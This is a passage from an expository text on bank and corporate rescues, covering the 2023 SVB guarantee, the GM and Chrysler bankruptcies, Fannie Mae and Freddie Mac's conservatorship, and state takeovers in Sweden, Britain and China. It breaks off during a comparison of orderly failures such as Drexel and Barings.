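The plan lasted two days. On Sunday morning Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said of the 2008 bailouts, "we're not going to do that again." That evening the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had lost about a fifth of its deposits on Friday. Officials feared that uninsured depositors would run from other regional banks next.

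Yellen had been talking about banks' owners and investors, and the government did let those at both banks take their losses. It also charged other banks the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, about $16 billion. So officials kept part of the 2010 promise. But they used the exception in the 1991 law much as Stern had expected, and for a bank that few people had considered too big to fail. Starling Insights remarks that authorities often fail to stick to good policies.

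The depositors had evidently not counted on a rescue, or they would have had no reason to run. Afterwards officials were ambiguous again. Yellen said the government might protect depositors at other banks if necessary, but did not promise to protect all of them. First Republic, another California bank with many uninsured depositors, lost more than $100 billion of deposits that quarter, and regulators closed it on May 1. The earlier rescue had made a guarantee more likely in the next case, but many First Republic depositors did not want to rely on one.

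### Were bankers counting on a rescue?

Many bankers may have taken too much risk because they misjudged it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that the heads of large US banks mostly kept their shares as the 2008 crisis approached, and lost a lot of money on them. Managers in the mortgage securities business seem to have believed in the housing boom they were financing. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at the homes these managers bought for themselves between 2004 and 2006 and found that, on average, they did not avoid the housing market or sell before prices fell, and some bought more.

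This fits the testimony of Lehman's executives, who told Congress they had not expected a bailout, and it is more convincing because the managers were spending their own money. Silicon Valley Bank's managers also had little to gain from a rescue of their depositors. The Federal Reserve's review called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The economist Paul Krugman blames financial crises mainly on weak regulation, and points out that the banks that collapsed in the Great Depression included many small ones, which are very unlikely to have thought they were too big to fail.

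But we can infer little about lenders' beliefs from evidence about bankers' beliefs. In the example where cheap credit made the risky project worth 5.6, only the creditors expected help. The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Farhi and Tirole note that if some banks take on too much short-term debt by mistake, a general rescue becomes more likely, which gives better-informed banks a reason to copy them.

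A believable promise not to rescue banks would make lenders more careful, but it would do little about risks that lenders and bankers both fail to see. Limits on banks' debt would reduce the damage whether or not they saw the risk, and these limits apply before a crisis, when officials have less reason to give in.

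## How did bankruptcy save GM and Chrysler?

In late 2008, two of the three big Detroit carmakers, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, were running out of cash. Officials feared neither would survive an ordinary bankruptcy reorganization. They kept both companies operating with loans for several months, then financed two unusually fast bankruptcies, which took about six weeks each.

### Why ordinary bankruptcy looked impossible

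A bankrupt company still has to pay its workers and suppliers. It usually borrows the money from a lender who gets repaid before the existing creditors. In the winter after Lehman's failure, no private lender would offer the carmakers such a loan. The Treasury eventually provided about $30 billion for GM's bankruptcy.

Another problem was that people might stop buying cars from a bankrupt company, since they would depend on it for years of repairs and spare parts. About 90% of buyers also needed a loan, and the two carmakers' finance companies were struggling to raise money, according to *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009). This report came from the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee TARP, the 2008 rescue fund.

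The danger to other firms came mainly through suppliers. GM bought parts from more than 11,000 of them, and many also supplied its competitors. Suppose a seat maker sells $50 million of seats a year to GM, $30 million to Ford and $20 million to Toyota. Materials and wages take 70% of its sales and its fixed costs are $25 million, so it makes a profit of $5 million. If GM closes, the seat maker has an annual loss of $10 million, and GM may never pay for the seats already delivered. If the seat maker then closes too, Ford and Toyota have no seats for their cars.

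A factory can't finish a car without its seats, whereas a bank can write off a small loss. Ford or Toyota could have paid this seat maker more to keep it open, but they would have had to do the same for many other suppliers while car sales were collapsing. Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, therefore supported help for his competitors. He told Congress in December 2008 that their supplier networks overlapped with Ford's by about 80%, and that a competitor's bankruptcy could disrupt Ford's production within days.

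### From bridge loans to bankruptcy

On December 10 the House of Representatives voted to lend GM and Chrysler $14 billion, but the bill failed in the Senate the next day. That left TARP, which was authorized to buy troubled assets from a "financial institution". The Bush administration had said that carmakers did not qualify, but on December 19 it reversed itself and announced TARP loans of $13.4 billion for GM and $4 billion for Chrysler. The oversight panel called the legal basis debatable, but the law was ambiguous enough that nobody managed to challenge the loans effectively.

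Under the loan terms, each company had to submit a plan by February 17, 2009, for becoming profitable enough to repay the government. If the president rejected GM's plan, the company would have to repay its loans within 30 days, which would push it into bankruptcy.

President Obama's auto task force found both plans inadequate. GM assumed that its market share would shrink by 0.3 percentage points a year, although it had been shrinking by about 0.7 points a year for three decades. On March 30 Obama gave GM another 60 days and about $6 billion more, and announced that its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, was leaving.

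Chrysler was in worse shape than GM, and the task force did not think it could survive alone. Task force members were almost evenly split over whether to save it. Austan Goolsbee, an economist who worked with the task force, argued that if Chrysler closed, many of its customers would buy from GM or Ford instead, which would protect jobs at those two companies. Supporters of a rescue worried about Chrysler's workers and suppliers in a deep recession. Obama gave Chrysler 30 days to reach an agreement with the Italian carmaker Fiat.

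Chrysler owed lenders $6.9 billion, secured on nearly all of its assets. The Treasury offered them $2 billion, but investors with 30% of the debt refused. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30, and GM followed on June 1.

### Selling the good assets

In an ordinary reorganization, agreeing on a plan and having creditors vote on it can take years. GM and Chrysler instead used Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a bankrupt company sell its assets without a creditor vote if a judge finds a good business reason for the sale.

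The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016) explains how this worked at GM. A new company, mostly owned by the Treasury, took over the factories, the main brands and the contracts it wanted. It bought them "free and clear", so people with claims against the old company could not pursue the new one. But the new company did accept 15 categories of the old one's liabilities, including warranty repairs and accidents that happened after the sale. The old company kept about $1.2 billion in cash, some property and most of the debts. It changed its name to Motors Liquidation Company and spent years settling claims.

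The judge heard more than 850 objections in three days and approved the sale on July 5. It closed on July 10, 40 days after GM filed. Chrysler's sale took 42 days.

The government also had to keep customers and suppliers from leaving. It set aside 125% of the expected warranty costs on cars sold during the restructuring. A separate program of up to $5 billion guaranteed payment for parts that suppliers had already shipped.

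### Who got what

| Group | Chrysler | GM |
|---|---|---|
| Old shareholders | Lost everything | Lost everything |
| Main secured lenders | $2 billion for $6.9 billion of debt | Full repayment |
| Bondholders and other unsecured creditors left behind | Nothing | 10% of the new company, with rights to buy another 15% |
| Union health fund | $4.6 billion note and 67.7% of the new company, falling to 55% if Fiat met its targets | $2.5 billion note, $6.5 billion of preferred stock and 17.5% of the new company, with rights to buy another 2.5% |
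| US Treasury | About 10% of the new company, plus loans to it | 61% of the new company, plus $9.2 billion in debt and preferred stock |
| Dealers | 789 of nearly 3,200 to close | About 1,300 of 6,000 to close |

Fiat received 20% of the new Chrysler in exchange for technology and management, and could earn another 15%. Most of Chrysler's suppliers kept their contracts with the new company. Canada and Ontario helped pay for both rescues and received about 12% of the new GM.

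Workers gave up automatic cost-of-living raises and some other benefits. GM's workers also lost bonuses and two days of paid holiday, and their union estimated the company's savings at $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year. The carmakers had promised cash to the fund that pays for retired workers' medical care, but the fund had to accept shares and notes for much of what they owed.

### Did the rescue cheat the lenders?

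The strongest objection is that Chrysler's bankruptcy broke the rules of priority, as three Indiana pension funds that had lent to the company argued in court. Chrysler's secured lenders, who would have ranked ahead of unsecured creditors in a liquidation, received 29 cents on the dollar. The union health fund, which had an unsecured claim of $10.6 billion, received shares and a $4.6 billion note. The note alone was worth up to 43 cents on the dollar.

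The government answered that the health fund received nothing from the old Chrysler. The new company gave the fund the note and shares in exchange for a labor contract, which the company needed to run the factories. A buyer may choose whom to pay, just as the new company chose to keep most suppliers. On this view, the lenders lost out only if someone else would have paid more than $2 billion for the assets. No other bidder appeared, and the bankruptcy court accepted that a liquidation would have raised less.

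But the sale was a poor test of what the assets were worth. The legal scholars Mark Roe and David Skeel pointed out that the auction rules favored bidders who would also take on the union agreement, which discouraged anyone who wanted only the factories or the Jeep brand. Lenders holding most of the secured debt supported the deal, but four banks that had received TARP money held about 70% of that debt, and some creditors suspected that the Treasury had pressured those banks. The pension funds lost in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court declined to stop the sale. In December 2009 it set aside the appeals court's opinion because the dispute had become moot, so the legal question stayed open.

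At GM the bondholders and the health fund were both unsecured creditors, but the health fund did much better. Suppose the new GM's shares were worth $40 billion. The bondholders and the old company's other unsecured creditors, excluding the health fund, had claims of about $32 billion and would have received $4 billion of shares. The health fund had a claim of about $20 billion and would have received $7 billion of shares and $9 billion in notes and preferred stock. Rights to buy more shares would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

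The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* concludes that the government distorted the bankruptcy process to save companies that might have survived an ordinary bankruptcy, perhaps with less intrusive help. For example, the Treasury could have guaranteed a private loan and left the creditors to negotiate. That would have solved the shortage of credit and might have treated lenders more evenly. But it would probably have taken longer, and GM was losing more than $100 million a day while its customers decided whether to trust it.

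### What the rescue cost and what it saved

The government put about $80 billion into the carmakers and their finance companies and got back about $70 billion. GM accounted for most of the loss, since the Treasury invested $49.5 billion in it and recovered about $39 billion. The Congressional Budget Office had expected a much larger loss, predicting $40 billion in September 2009 and cutting its estimate to $19 billion by January 2011, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *January Oversight Report* (2011).

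In December 2008 the White House estimated that a near-term failure of the American carmakers would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs, including those at suppliers and dealers. The rescue's final public cost was about $9 billion, or roughly $8,000 for each of those jobs. But the estimate is for a collapse, and competitors would eventually have hired some of those workers to build more cars. If the rescue saved only a tenth as many jobs, each one cost about $80,000.

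The Center for Automotive Research (2010) reports a forecast that avoiding the worst case would improve public budgets by $32.3 billion over 2009 and 2010, through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. A third of that would have covered the government's loss. The savings depend on how likely the worst case was. In November 2008, the center estimated that nearly 3 million jobs could be lost, but only if all three Detroit carmakers stopped production and the resulting parts shortage also shut foreign-owned factories in the United States.

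Critics could reasonably argue that liquidation would have cost the Treasury less up front, since it would have avoided the public loans. It might still have cost more overall because of unemployment benefits and lost tax revenue. That argument is weaker for Chrysler, since GM and Ford would have picked up some of its sales. In a 2015 article, Goolsbee and Alan Krueger judged that the rescue had gone better than they expected, but both had worked on it, and the recovery of the wider economy also lifted car sales.

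The carmakers' owners and many of their lenders took heavy losses, unlike the creditors of Continental Illinois and AIG. This should have made investors less confident that a rescue would protect them. The Congressional Oversight Panel nevertheless warned in *Taxpayers Now Appear Likely to Recover Billions More Than First Expected* (2011) that moral hazard remained, and a large manufacturer could now hope for help that had previously gone mostly to financial firms.

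### The defect that passed through bankruptcy

Some of GM's small cars had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy keychain or a bump from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

GM approved the switch in 2002 although it had never passed the company's own tests. Customers soon complained that their cars were stalling, but GM treated this as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. It rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015). For two million cars, the change would have cost less than $2 million.

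In 2006 engineers redesigned the switch without changing its part number, which made the change hard to notice. The following year GM's legal department received a Wisconsin state trooper's report that linked airbags failing to inflate to a switch that had moved out of position. By May 2009, weeks before the bankruptcy, staff had concluded that the switch was one of the two most likely causes of the airbag failures. GM did not disclose the problem in the bankruptcy.

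The new company also delayed. Its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. The rules gave GM five days to tell the federal safety regulator, but it did not do so until February 2014. Meanwhile, dealers sold used cars that had the defective switch and came with a GM certificate of safety. GM eventually recalled more than 2 million cars over the switch. In 2015 it admitted misleading the regulator and the public, and forfeited $900 million under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

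GM at first knew of 13 deaths, but its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, linked 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch (Fortune, 2015). The fund rejected another 349 death claims. In 74% of the deaths it accepted, the people in the car were partly responsible, for example because they were speeding or not wearing seat belts (CNNMoney, 2015), but they still needed working airbags. The fund paid about $595 million, including for crashes before the bankruptcy, which GM could have tried to exclude (Just Auto).

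Many other owners sued. The new GM had accepted responsibility for accidents after the sale, but it argued that the "free and clear" order blocked claims over earlier crashes and the cars' lost value. The lost value alone came to an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion. In July 2016 the appeals court ruled that GM could not use the sale order against the owners of cars with the defective switch. The old GM knew or should have known about the defect, and the law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first buyers, so it should have written to them about the sale rather than relying on newspaper notices. Enforcing the order without that notice would violate the owners' constitutional right to due process.

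GM argued in its appeal to the Supreme Court that this punished a good-faith buyer for the seller's failure to give notice (General Motors 2017). The Court declined to hear the case in April 2017, so the suits could go ahead. The owners still had to prove that the new company was liable for the old one's conduct, a question the American Bankruptcy Institute notes the appeals court had not decided.

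The bankruptcy judge thought hearing from these owners would have changed nothing, because he would never have let GM go into liquidation. The appeals court agreed that liquidation would have been catastrophic, but it did not accept that the sale therefore had to go through on its existing terms. The Treasury and GM had already changed the terms after state officials asked them to honor laws protecting buyers of faulty cars. Because GM was losing so much money each day and depended on its customers' trust, owners who knew about the switch could have demanded better terms in return for not delaying the sale.

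## What happens when the state takes the firm over?

The US Treasury left the new GM's managers to run the company and sold its last shares in December 2013. Other governments have kept firms for much longer. A government that owns a firm can in principle order it to close, whereas a regulator may struggle to make private owners close theirs. But an owner also collects the firm's profits and bears the losses from closing it. In practice, governments have mostly closed the parts of failed firms that few people depended on and kept the rest running.

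### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep money flowing into American mortgages. They buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities, and promise investors that they will cover any payment a borrower misses. Private shareholders owned both companies. In September 2008, as more borrowers defaulted, the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put them into conservatorship.

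The Treasury promised to cover any gap between each company's debts and its assets, up to a limit that was at first $100 billion per company. In return it received preferred stock with a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock for almost nothing, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026). Both chief executives lost their jobs. Shareholders lost their votes and dividends, though their shares kept trading. Investors in the companies' ordinary bonds and mortgage securities took no losses.

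The 10% dividend soon caused trouble, because a company that earned too little to pay it had to borrow the difference from the Treasury. A company that had drawn $100 billion, for example, would owe $10 billion a year. If it earned only $6 billion, it would have to borrow the other $4 billion, and the next year it would owe 10% of $104 billion. In August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced this dividend with a "profit sweep", which took all of each company's net worth above a small reserve. Under the sweep, the company in this example would pay about $6 billion in a bad year and perhaps $50 billion in a very good one, without reducing the original $100 billion it owed.

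FHFA defended the sweep in *Changes to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements* (2012) as a way to stop the companies from borrowing to pay dividends while they shrank. In an announcement reproduced by Wei (2012) in *The US Treasury Takes Steps to Expedite Wind Down*, the Treasury said the changes would "help expedite the wind down" of both companies.

The wind-down never happened. The housing market recovered, and the companies' dividends to the Treasury reached just over $301 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*. Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual report, shows that it alone had received $119.8 billion from the Treasury and paid back $181.4 billion by the end of 2025. Shareholders complained that officials had taken the profits just as the companies were recovering. The Supreme Court ruled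 in 2021 that FHFA had acted within its powers as conservator, but in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million because the sweep had violated their reasonable expectations under the stock contracts.

Since 2019 the companies have been able to keep more of their profits, but the Treasury's claim on them grows by a dollar for each dollar they keep. According to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's net worth rose by $3.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, to $116.5 billion, and the Treasury's claim was due to rise by the same amount, to $238 billion. Private shareholders would get nothing in a liquidation at those values.

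Leaving conservatorship would be hard. At the end of 2025, Fannie Mae was $215 billion short of the capital it would need, including safety buffers. At profits of $14.4 billion a year, the company would need about 15 years to fill that gap. About $121 billion of the gap exists because the Treasury's preferred stock does not count as capital under the rules. The Treasury could cut the gap to roughly $94 billion by exchanging that stock for common shares, but existing shareholders would then own much less of the company. FHFA also needs the Treasury's consent to end the conservatorship, unless it has to put the company into receivership.

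The Trump administration wanted to return Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to private investors but has not done so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that officials would probably tackle the ownership question "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). An analyst at the investment bank KBW expected there to be less time to act in 2027 as attention turned to the 2028 election (Finkelstein, 2026, *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years*). The effort had collapsed by November, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026).

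Meanwhile the government has gained its own reasons to keep the companies going. The U.S. Treasury valued its stakes in them at $374.5 billion in September 2025. In 2011 Congress paid for a temporary payroll tax cut by raising the fees the companies charge for their guarantees. The increase, which Congress has since extended to 2032, brings in more than $6 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office regards both companies as "effectively part of the government" (*Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget*).

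Conservatorship has still changed how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac work. They are allowed to hold far fewer mortgages on their own books, and FHFA has made them standardize their securities and pass more of the risk of default to private investors. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2026) warns that private owners seeking profit could undo some of that standardization. The risk of losing these reforms has become another argument for keeping the companies under state control.

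### Sweden's companies for bad loans

Sweden's banks lent heavily against property in the late 1980s, and many of the loans went bad when prices fell. In September 1992 the government promised that no creditor of a Swedish bank would lose money, but it did not extend that promise to shareholders.

The state had to take over two large banks. Nordbanken got into trouble even though the government already owned about 70% of it, and the government bought out the other shareholders. Gota Bank's parent company went bankrupt, its shareholders lost everything, and the state took over the bank.

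The government moved the worst loans into two companies, Securum for Nordbanken and Retriva for Gota. Suppose a bank has loans with a face value of 100, of which 20 have gone bad and will bring in only 12. Its assets are worth 92 and it owes 95, so it is insolvent by 3. The state sets up a new company and lends it 12 to buy the bad loans. The bank still has assets of 92, and needs 11 in new capital to end up with equity of 8. It can attract lenders and buyers again because it no longer holds loans that nobody can value. The new company has no depositors, so it can close when it has sold what it owns.

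Securum took over loans with a face value of about 67 billion kronor. Officials expected its work to take 10 years or more, but it finished in 1997, partly because property prices recovered. Gota merged into Nordbanken, which later became part of Nordea, and the state sold its last Nordea shares in 2013.

The Swedish government spent about 65 billion kronor, or about 4% of GDP, on supporting banks. Estimates of the final cost range from about 2% of GDP to almost nothing, depending largely on whether they include the later rise in the value of the state's Nordea shares.

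### Northern Rock and RBS

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in the north of England, raised much of its money from financial markets instead of savers. When that funding became scarce in 2007, it asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, which started a run on its deposits. The government nationalized it in February 2008. An independent valuer later decided that its shareholders should get no compensation, because the law required him to value the bank as if all state support had ended.

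The Treasury planned for Northern Rock to shrink, repay its emergency loan and return to private owners. Within months the bank's losses were higher than expected, and it asked for another £3 billion of capital. According to the National Audit Office (2012), which examines government spending for Parliament, the Treasury then considered closing the bank immediately but rejected this as poor value for money. The Treasury also rejected the original plan because it would have put more public money at risk.

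In 2010 the government split the bank, much as Sweden had done. The savings accounts and some good mortgages went to a new bank, which Virgin Money bought the following year. The state kept the other mortgages and took on no new customers for them. *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc*, another National Audit Office report, estimated that taxpayers would lose £480 million of the £1.4 billion they had invested in the new bank.

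A state company called UK Asset Resolution ran down the old mortgages together with those of Bradford & Bingley, another failed lender. One £13 billion sale was the government's largest-ever sale of financial assets, according to the National Audit Office's *The £13 billion sale of former Northern Rock assets* (2022). The company repaid its £48.7 billion government loan (City AM, *Crisis-era 'bad bank' repays last of government loan*). In February 2021, it agreed to sell its last loans, with the taxpayer "fully repaid", according to *UK Asset Resolution*, a page by UKGI, the body that manages the government's shareholdings.

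A rescue can have a net cost even when the government gets its cash back. The National Audit Office cited an estimate that taxpayers would recover their cash and the cost of borrowing it, but would still lose about £2 billion in present value. If a government lends £100 to a risky borrower and gets back £110 after five years, it has earned about 2% a year. A private lender would have wanted a higher return for taking that risk, and the present-value estimate counts the difference as a cost.

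RBS was far larger. The government put £45.5 billion into it in 2008 and 2009 and at one point owned 84.4% of it. A separate company held the government's shares to keep the bank at arm's length from ministers. RBS closed much of its investment bank. It also sold its American bank and its insurance business, partly because the European Commission required sales in return for approving the aid. The bank's assets fell from more than £2 trillion to about £700 billion, while its customers kept their accounts.

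The government sold its last shares in RBS, by then renamed NatWest, on May 30, 2025. The table uses figures that Reynolds (2025), the minister responsible, gave to Parliament.

| RBS rescue | Billions of pounds |
|---|---|
| Capital the government put in | 45.5 |
| Proceeds from selling shares | 24.8 |
| Dividends, including a payment to end special dividend rights | 6.4 |
| Fees for guarantees and standby capital | 3.8 |
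| Shortfall | 10.5 |

The government had paid an average of 502p a share for RBS, according to Scottish Financial News' *RBS-owner NatWest returns to full private ownership*, and sold the shares for an average of about 284p. But it made £900 million on Lloyds, another rescued bank. The RBS shortfall excludes interest on the money the government borrowed for the rescue. Reynolds argued that letting RBS fail would have cost the economy far more than £10.5 billion, which is very likely given the bank's size in 2008.

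State ownership did not stop RBS from treating customers badly. A review for Britain's financial conduct regulator found widespread mistreatment of small businesses by the RBS unit for struggling borrowers between 2008 and 2013. The government was the majority owner for most of that time, but it had chosen not to manage the bank day to day.

### Anbang and Baoshang

In China, regulators have taken over failing financial firms and often prosecuted the people who had controlled them. Anbang, an insurance group, grew quickly by selling short-term investment products with high returns, and bought hotels abroad, including New York's Waldorf Astoria. The insurance regulator took control in February 2018, and a Shanghai court later sentenced Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui, to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement.

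A fund financed by the insurance industry put in 60.8 billion yuan, nearly $10 billion at the time, and came to own about 98% of Anbang. The new managers sold assets and paid customers as their products matured. By January 2020 they had paid out on about 1.5 trillion yuan of short- and medium-term products without a default.

In 2019 the authorities created a new insurer, Dajia, to take over Anbang's sound businesses. Anbang applied to dissolve the following year, and in 2024 the regulator approved its bankruptcy in principle. But the state has had difficulty exiting the business. The insurance fund put nearly all of Dajia up for sale in 2021 and failed to find a buyer.

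Baoshang Bank, in Inner Mongolia, went through a similar process, but some of its large creditors lost money. Its main owner, the conglomerate Tomorrow Holdings, had borrowed about 156 billion yuan from the bank through shell companies and did not repay it. On May 24, 2019, the central bank and the banking regulator took control and asked China Construction Bank, a large state bank, to run Baoshang's business.

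The authorities protected all individual savers, although deposit insurance normally covered only 500,000 yuan each. They also fully protected companies and other banks with claims of up to 50 million yuan. Larger creditors had to negotiate, and the authorities initially guaranteed about 90% of their claims on average. A bank owed 500 million yuan might therefore have lost 50 million. Holders of 6.5 billion yuan of subordinated bonds lost everything.

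A loss of 10% was enough to make many Chinese banks refuse to lend to small banks or demand better collateral, because they had assumed that the state would support every other bank. The central bank supplied extra cash and backed new debt issued by Bank of Jinzhou, another weak lender. When the authorities restructured Bank of Jinzhou and Hengfeng Bank later that year, state investors put in money, and the two banks' ordinary creditors did not take losses like those at Baoshang.

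A new local bank, Mengshang, took over Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia, and Huishang Bank took over its branches outside the region. What remained of Baoshang had assets of less than 500 million yuan and debts of about 206 billion. A Beijing court declared it bankrupt in February 2021. The authorities could close the old bank without ending its services because other banks had already taken them over.

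### HNA, Huarong and Evergrande

HNA began as an airline on the southern island of Hainan and borrowed heavily to buy businesses around the world and large stakes in Hilton and Deutsche Bank. In February 2020, as the pandemic emptied its planes, the provincial government sent in a team to manage the company's problems. A year later, 321 HNA companies entered a joint court reorganization, and creditors claimed roughly 1 trillion yuan.

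The airlines kept flying throughout. Fangda, a private steel group, bought control of them, and a state-owned Hainan company took over the airport business. The reorganization wiped out the founders' stakes, and police detained HNA's chairman, Chen Feng, and its chief executive. Instead of cash, many large creditors received shares or part of a trust that held the group's other assets. Local officials thus kept the services going without the state becoming their permanent owner.

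Huarong was already a state company when it got into trouble. The government had set it up in 1999, along with three similar companies, to buy bad loans from the big state banks and dispose of them within about 10 years. The companies stayed open instead and expanded into other kinds of finance. Huarong's chairman, Lai Xiaomin, took about 1.8 billion yuan in bribes, and the government executed him in January 2021.

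Two months later Huarong delayed its annual accounts, and its bond prices fell sharply. It owed more than $20 billion on dollar bonds, and a default would have made foreign investors doubt other Chinese state companies too. The accounts, published in August, showed a loss of 102.9 billion yuan for 2020. Citic, a state conglomerate, and other state-backed investors then put in 42 billion yuan. Bondholders received full payment, while existing shareholders kept a much smaller share of the company. Huarong sold several businesses and now operates under Citic's name.

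The government did not give Evergrande's bondholders similar protection. Evergrande, a private property developer, owed more than $300 billion when it defaulted in December 2021. It had also taken buyers' money for hundreds of thousands of unfinished homes. The Guangdong provincial government sent in a team, and local governments controlled the accounts holding buyers' payments so that the money would go into construction.

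Evergrande's structure explains why home buyers and foreign creditors fared so differently. Foreign investors had lent mainly to companies at the top of the group, while local subsidiaries owned the building projects. Suppose a project has cash and unsold apartments worth 1,000 million yuan. It needs 700 million to finish homes that buyers have already paid for, and owes banks and builders another 400 million. The project then has no money left to send to its parent company to repay bondholders.

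Evergrande reported handing over about 300,000 homes in 2022, but some buyers waited years for theirs. In the summer of 2022, buyers at many developers' unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. The government responded with special loans for construction and later told banks to finance approved projects. People who had bought Evergrande's own investment products were worse off, because the company stopped repaying them in 2023.

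Police had already detained the company's founder, Hui Ka Yan, when a Hong Kong court ordered the parent company's liquidation in January 2024. In August 2025, just before the company was delisted from the Hong Kong stock exchange, the liquidators reported claims of about $45 billion and asset sales of about $255 million. If the liquidators recovered nothing more, creditors would get less than one cent on the dollar.

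### Can an owner order a closure more easily?

The cases differ less in whom the state protected than in what it did with the firm afterwards.

| Firm | Protected | Main losers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mortgage borrowers, bondholders | Shareholders | Still in conservatorship |
| Nordbanken and Gota | All creditors | Gota's shareholders | Merged and returned to private owners; bad-loan companies closed |
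| Northern Rock | Depositors | Shareholders | Split; new bank sold, old mortgages run down |
| RBS | Depositors, most other creditors | Shareholders, taxpayers | Shrunk and returned to private owners |
| Anbang | Policyholders | Founder | Old group closing; business continues at Dajia |
| Baoshang | Savers, smaller creditors | Owners, large creditors | Bankrupt; other banks took the business |
| HNA | Air passengers | Founders, many creditors | Broken up; airlines continue |
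| Huarong | Bondholders | Shareholders | Survives under state control |
| Evergrande | Many home buyers | Founder, foreign creditors, other investors | Parent in liquidation; work on homes continued |

Sweden and Britain offer the best evidence that state ownership makes closure easier. Their governments created companies to sell off old loans, and those companies closed when the work was done. Private owners might have held out for better prices or fought a forced sale in court. But these companies were easy to close because borrowers could repay their loans to any owner and nobody relied on the companies for new loans.

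A ban on new business probably mattered as much as ownership. Huarong started with much the same task as Securum, but the Chinese government let it expand. Huarong then acquired new customers, lenders and staff who would suffer if it closed.

State ownership can make a firm harder to close if the firm keeps serving the public. When the Treasury owned Northern Rock, it considered closing the bank immediately but decided against it. The government had lent the bank money and guaranteed its deposits, so a hurried sale would have hurt the public finances. Japan's government faces a similar conflict over TEPCO, which owns the Fukushima nuclear plant, because it needs the company's profits to help pay for the disaster.

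The same conflict would arise if a government took a stake in an AI company, as some people have proposed. Suppose that each year a product gives its users 5 of value beyond what they pay, earns a profit of 2 and does 8 of damage to other people. The product should be shut down regardless of who owns it, because the damage exceeds the total benefit of 7. But if the state receives the profit, a finance minister who shut the product down would have to replace that revenue with higher taxes or spending cuts. If the minister counts this as a further cost of 2, keeping the product looks better, by 9 to 8. The minister would still shut it down if the damage were 12, so the state's stake matters mainly when the damage is only slightly greater than the benefit.

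The power to order a closure may also be split between several parts of the government. FHFA runs Fannie Mae, the Treasury can veto the company's release, and only Congress can change its charter. The law requires FHFA to put the company into receivership if its debts exceed its assets for 60 days. But the Treasury has promised to cover that shortfall, with $113.9 billion still available to Fannie Mae, so this rule is unlikely ever to apply.

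Some governments take control of a firm because its owner wants to close it. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel planned to shut the company's two blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, which are very hard to restart once they cool. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that let ministers direct the company and keep the furnaces running. The government did not own British Steel at that point but still had to spend more than £200 million on it by the end of the year.

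A state owner may have reason to keep a firm going without protecting every creditor. Vanke, a large Chinese property developer, lost about 49 billion yuan in 2024. Its largest shareholder, the city of Shenzhen's metro company, installed a new chairman in January 2025 and lent Vanke around 30 billion yuan that year. In November the metro company tightened the terms of its loans, and Vanke asked some bondholders to wait for repayment.

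Governments usually take over firms whose closure would do serious harm, so the survival of most of these firms does not prove that state ownership saved them. The cases suggest that a firm's survival depends more on whether its customers have alternatives than on who owns it. Baoshang could close because its depositors could move to other banks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have no replacement of comparable size, and after 18 years of state control Fannie Mae alone still owns or guarantees about 24% of American single-family mortgage debt.

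## When have important firms failed in an orderly way?

Other governments have let important firms fail while somebody else kept their services running, as China did with Baoshang. The owners and some of the creditors lost their money in these cases.

| Firm | Size | Warning time | Who took over | Who lost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexel Burnham Lambert, US investment bank, 1990 | About $3.6 billion of assets | Months of trouble, then days without funding | Other brokers | Shareholders, unsecured lenders | Some trades settled late |
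| Barings, British merchant bank, 1995 | About £6 billion of assets | Three days | ING, a Dutch bank | Shareholders, some bondholders | Japanese shares fell nearly 4% in a day |
| Washington Mutual, US savings bank, 2008 | $307 billion of assets | Months of losses, then a ten-day run | JPMorgan Chase | Shareholders, bondholders | Run on Wachovia, another large bank |
| Banco Popular, Spanish bank, 2017 | €147 billion of assets | Months of losses, then a run of several days | Santander | Shareholders, holders of junior debt | Shares of a smaller Spanish bank fell sharply |
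| Carillion, British contractor, 2018 | 43,000 employees | Six months | An official, then other contractors | Shareholders, lenders, suppliers, pension scheme members | Two hospitals opened years late |

### Drexel and Barings

Drexel dominated the market for junk bonds, the high-interest debt of risky companies. It had pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and junk bond prices were falling. Its parent company relied on commercial paper, which investors stopped renewing. The parent then took cash out of its brokerage business until regulators stopped it. In February 1990 officials told Drexel's chief executive that no help was coming, and the parent filed for bankruptcy the next day. Gerald Corrigan, one of those officials, recommended constructive ambiguity to the Senate three months later.

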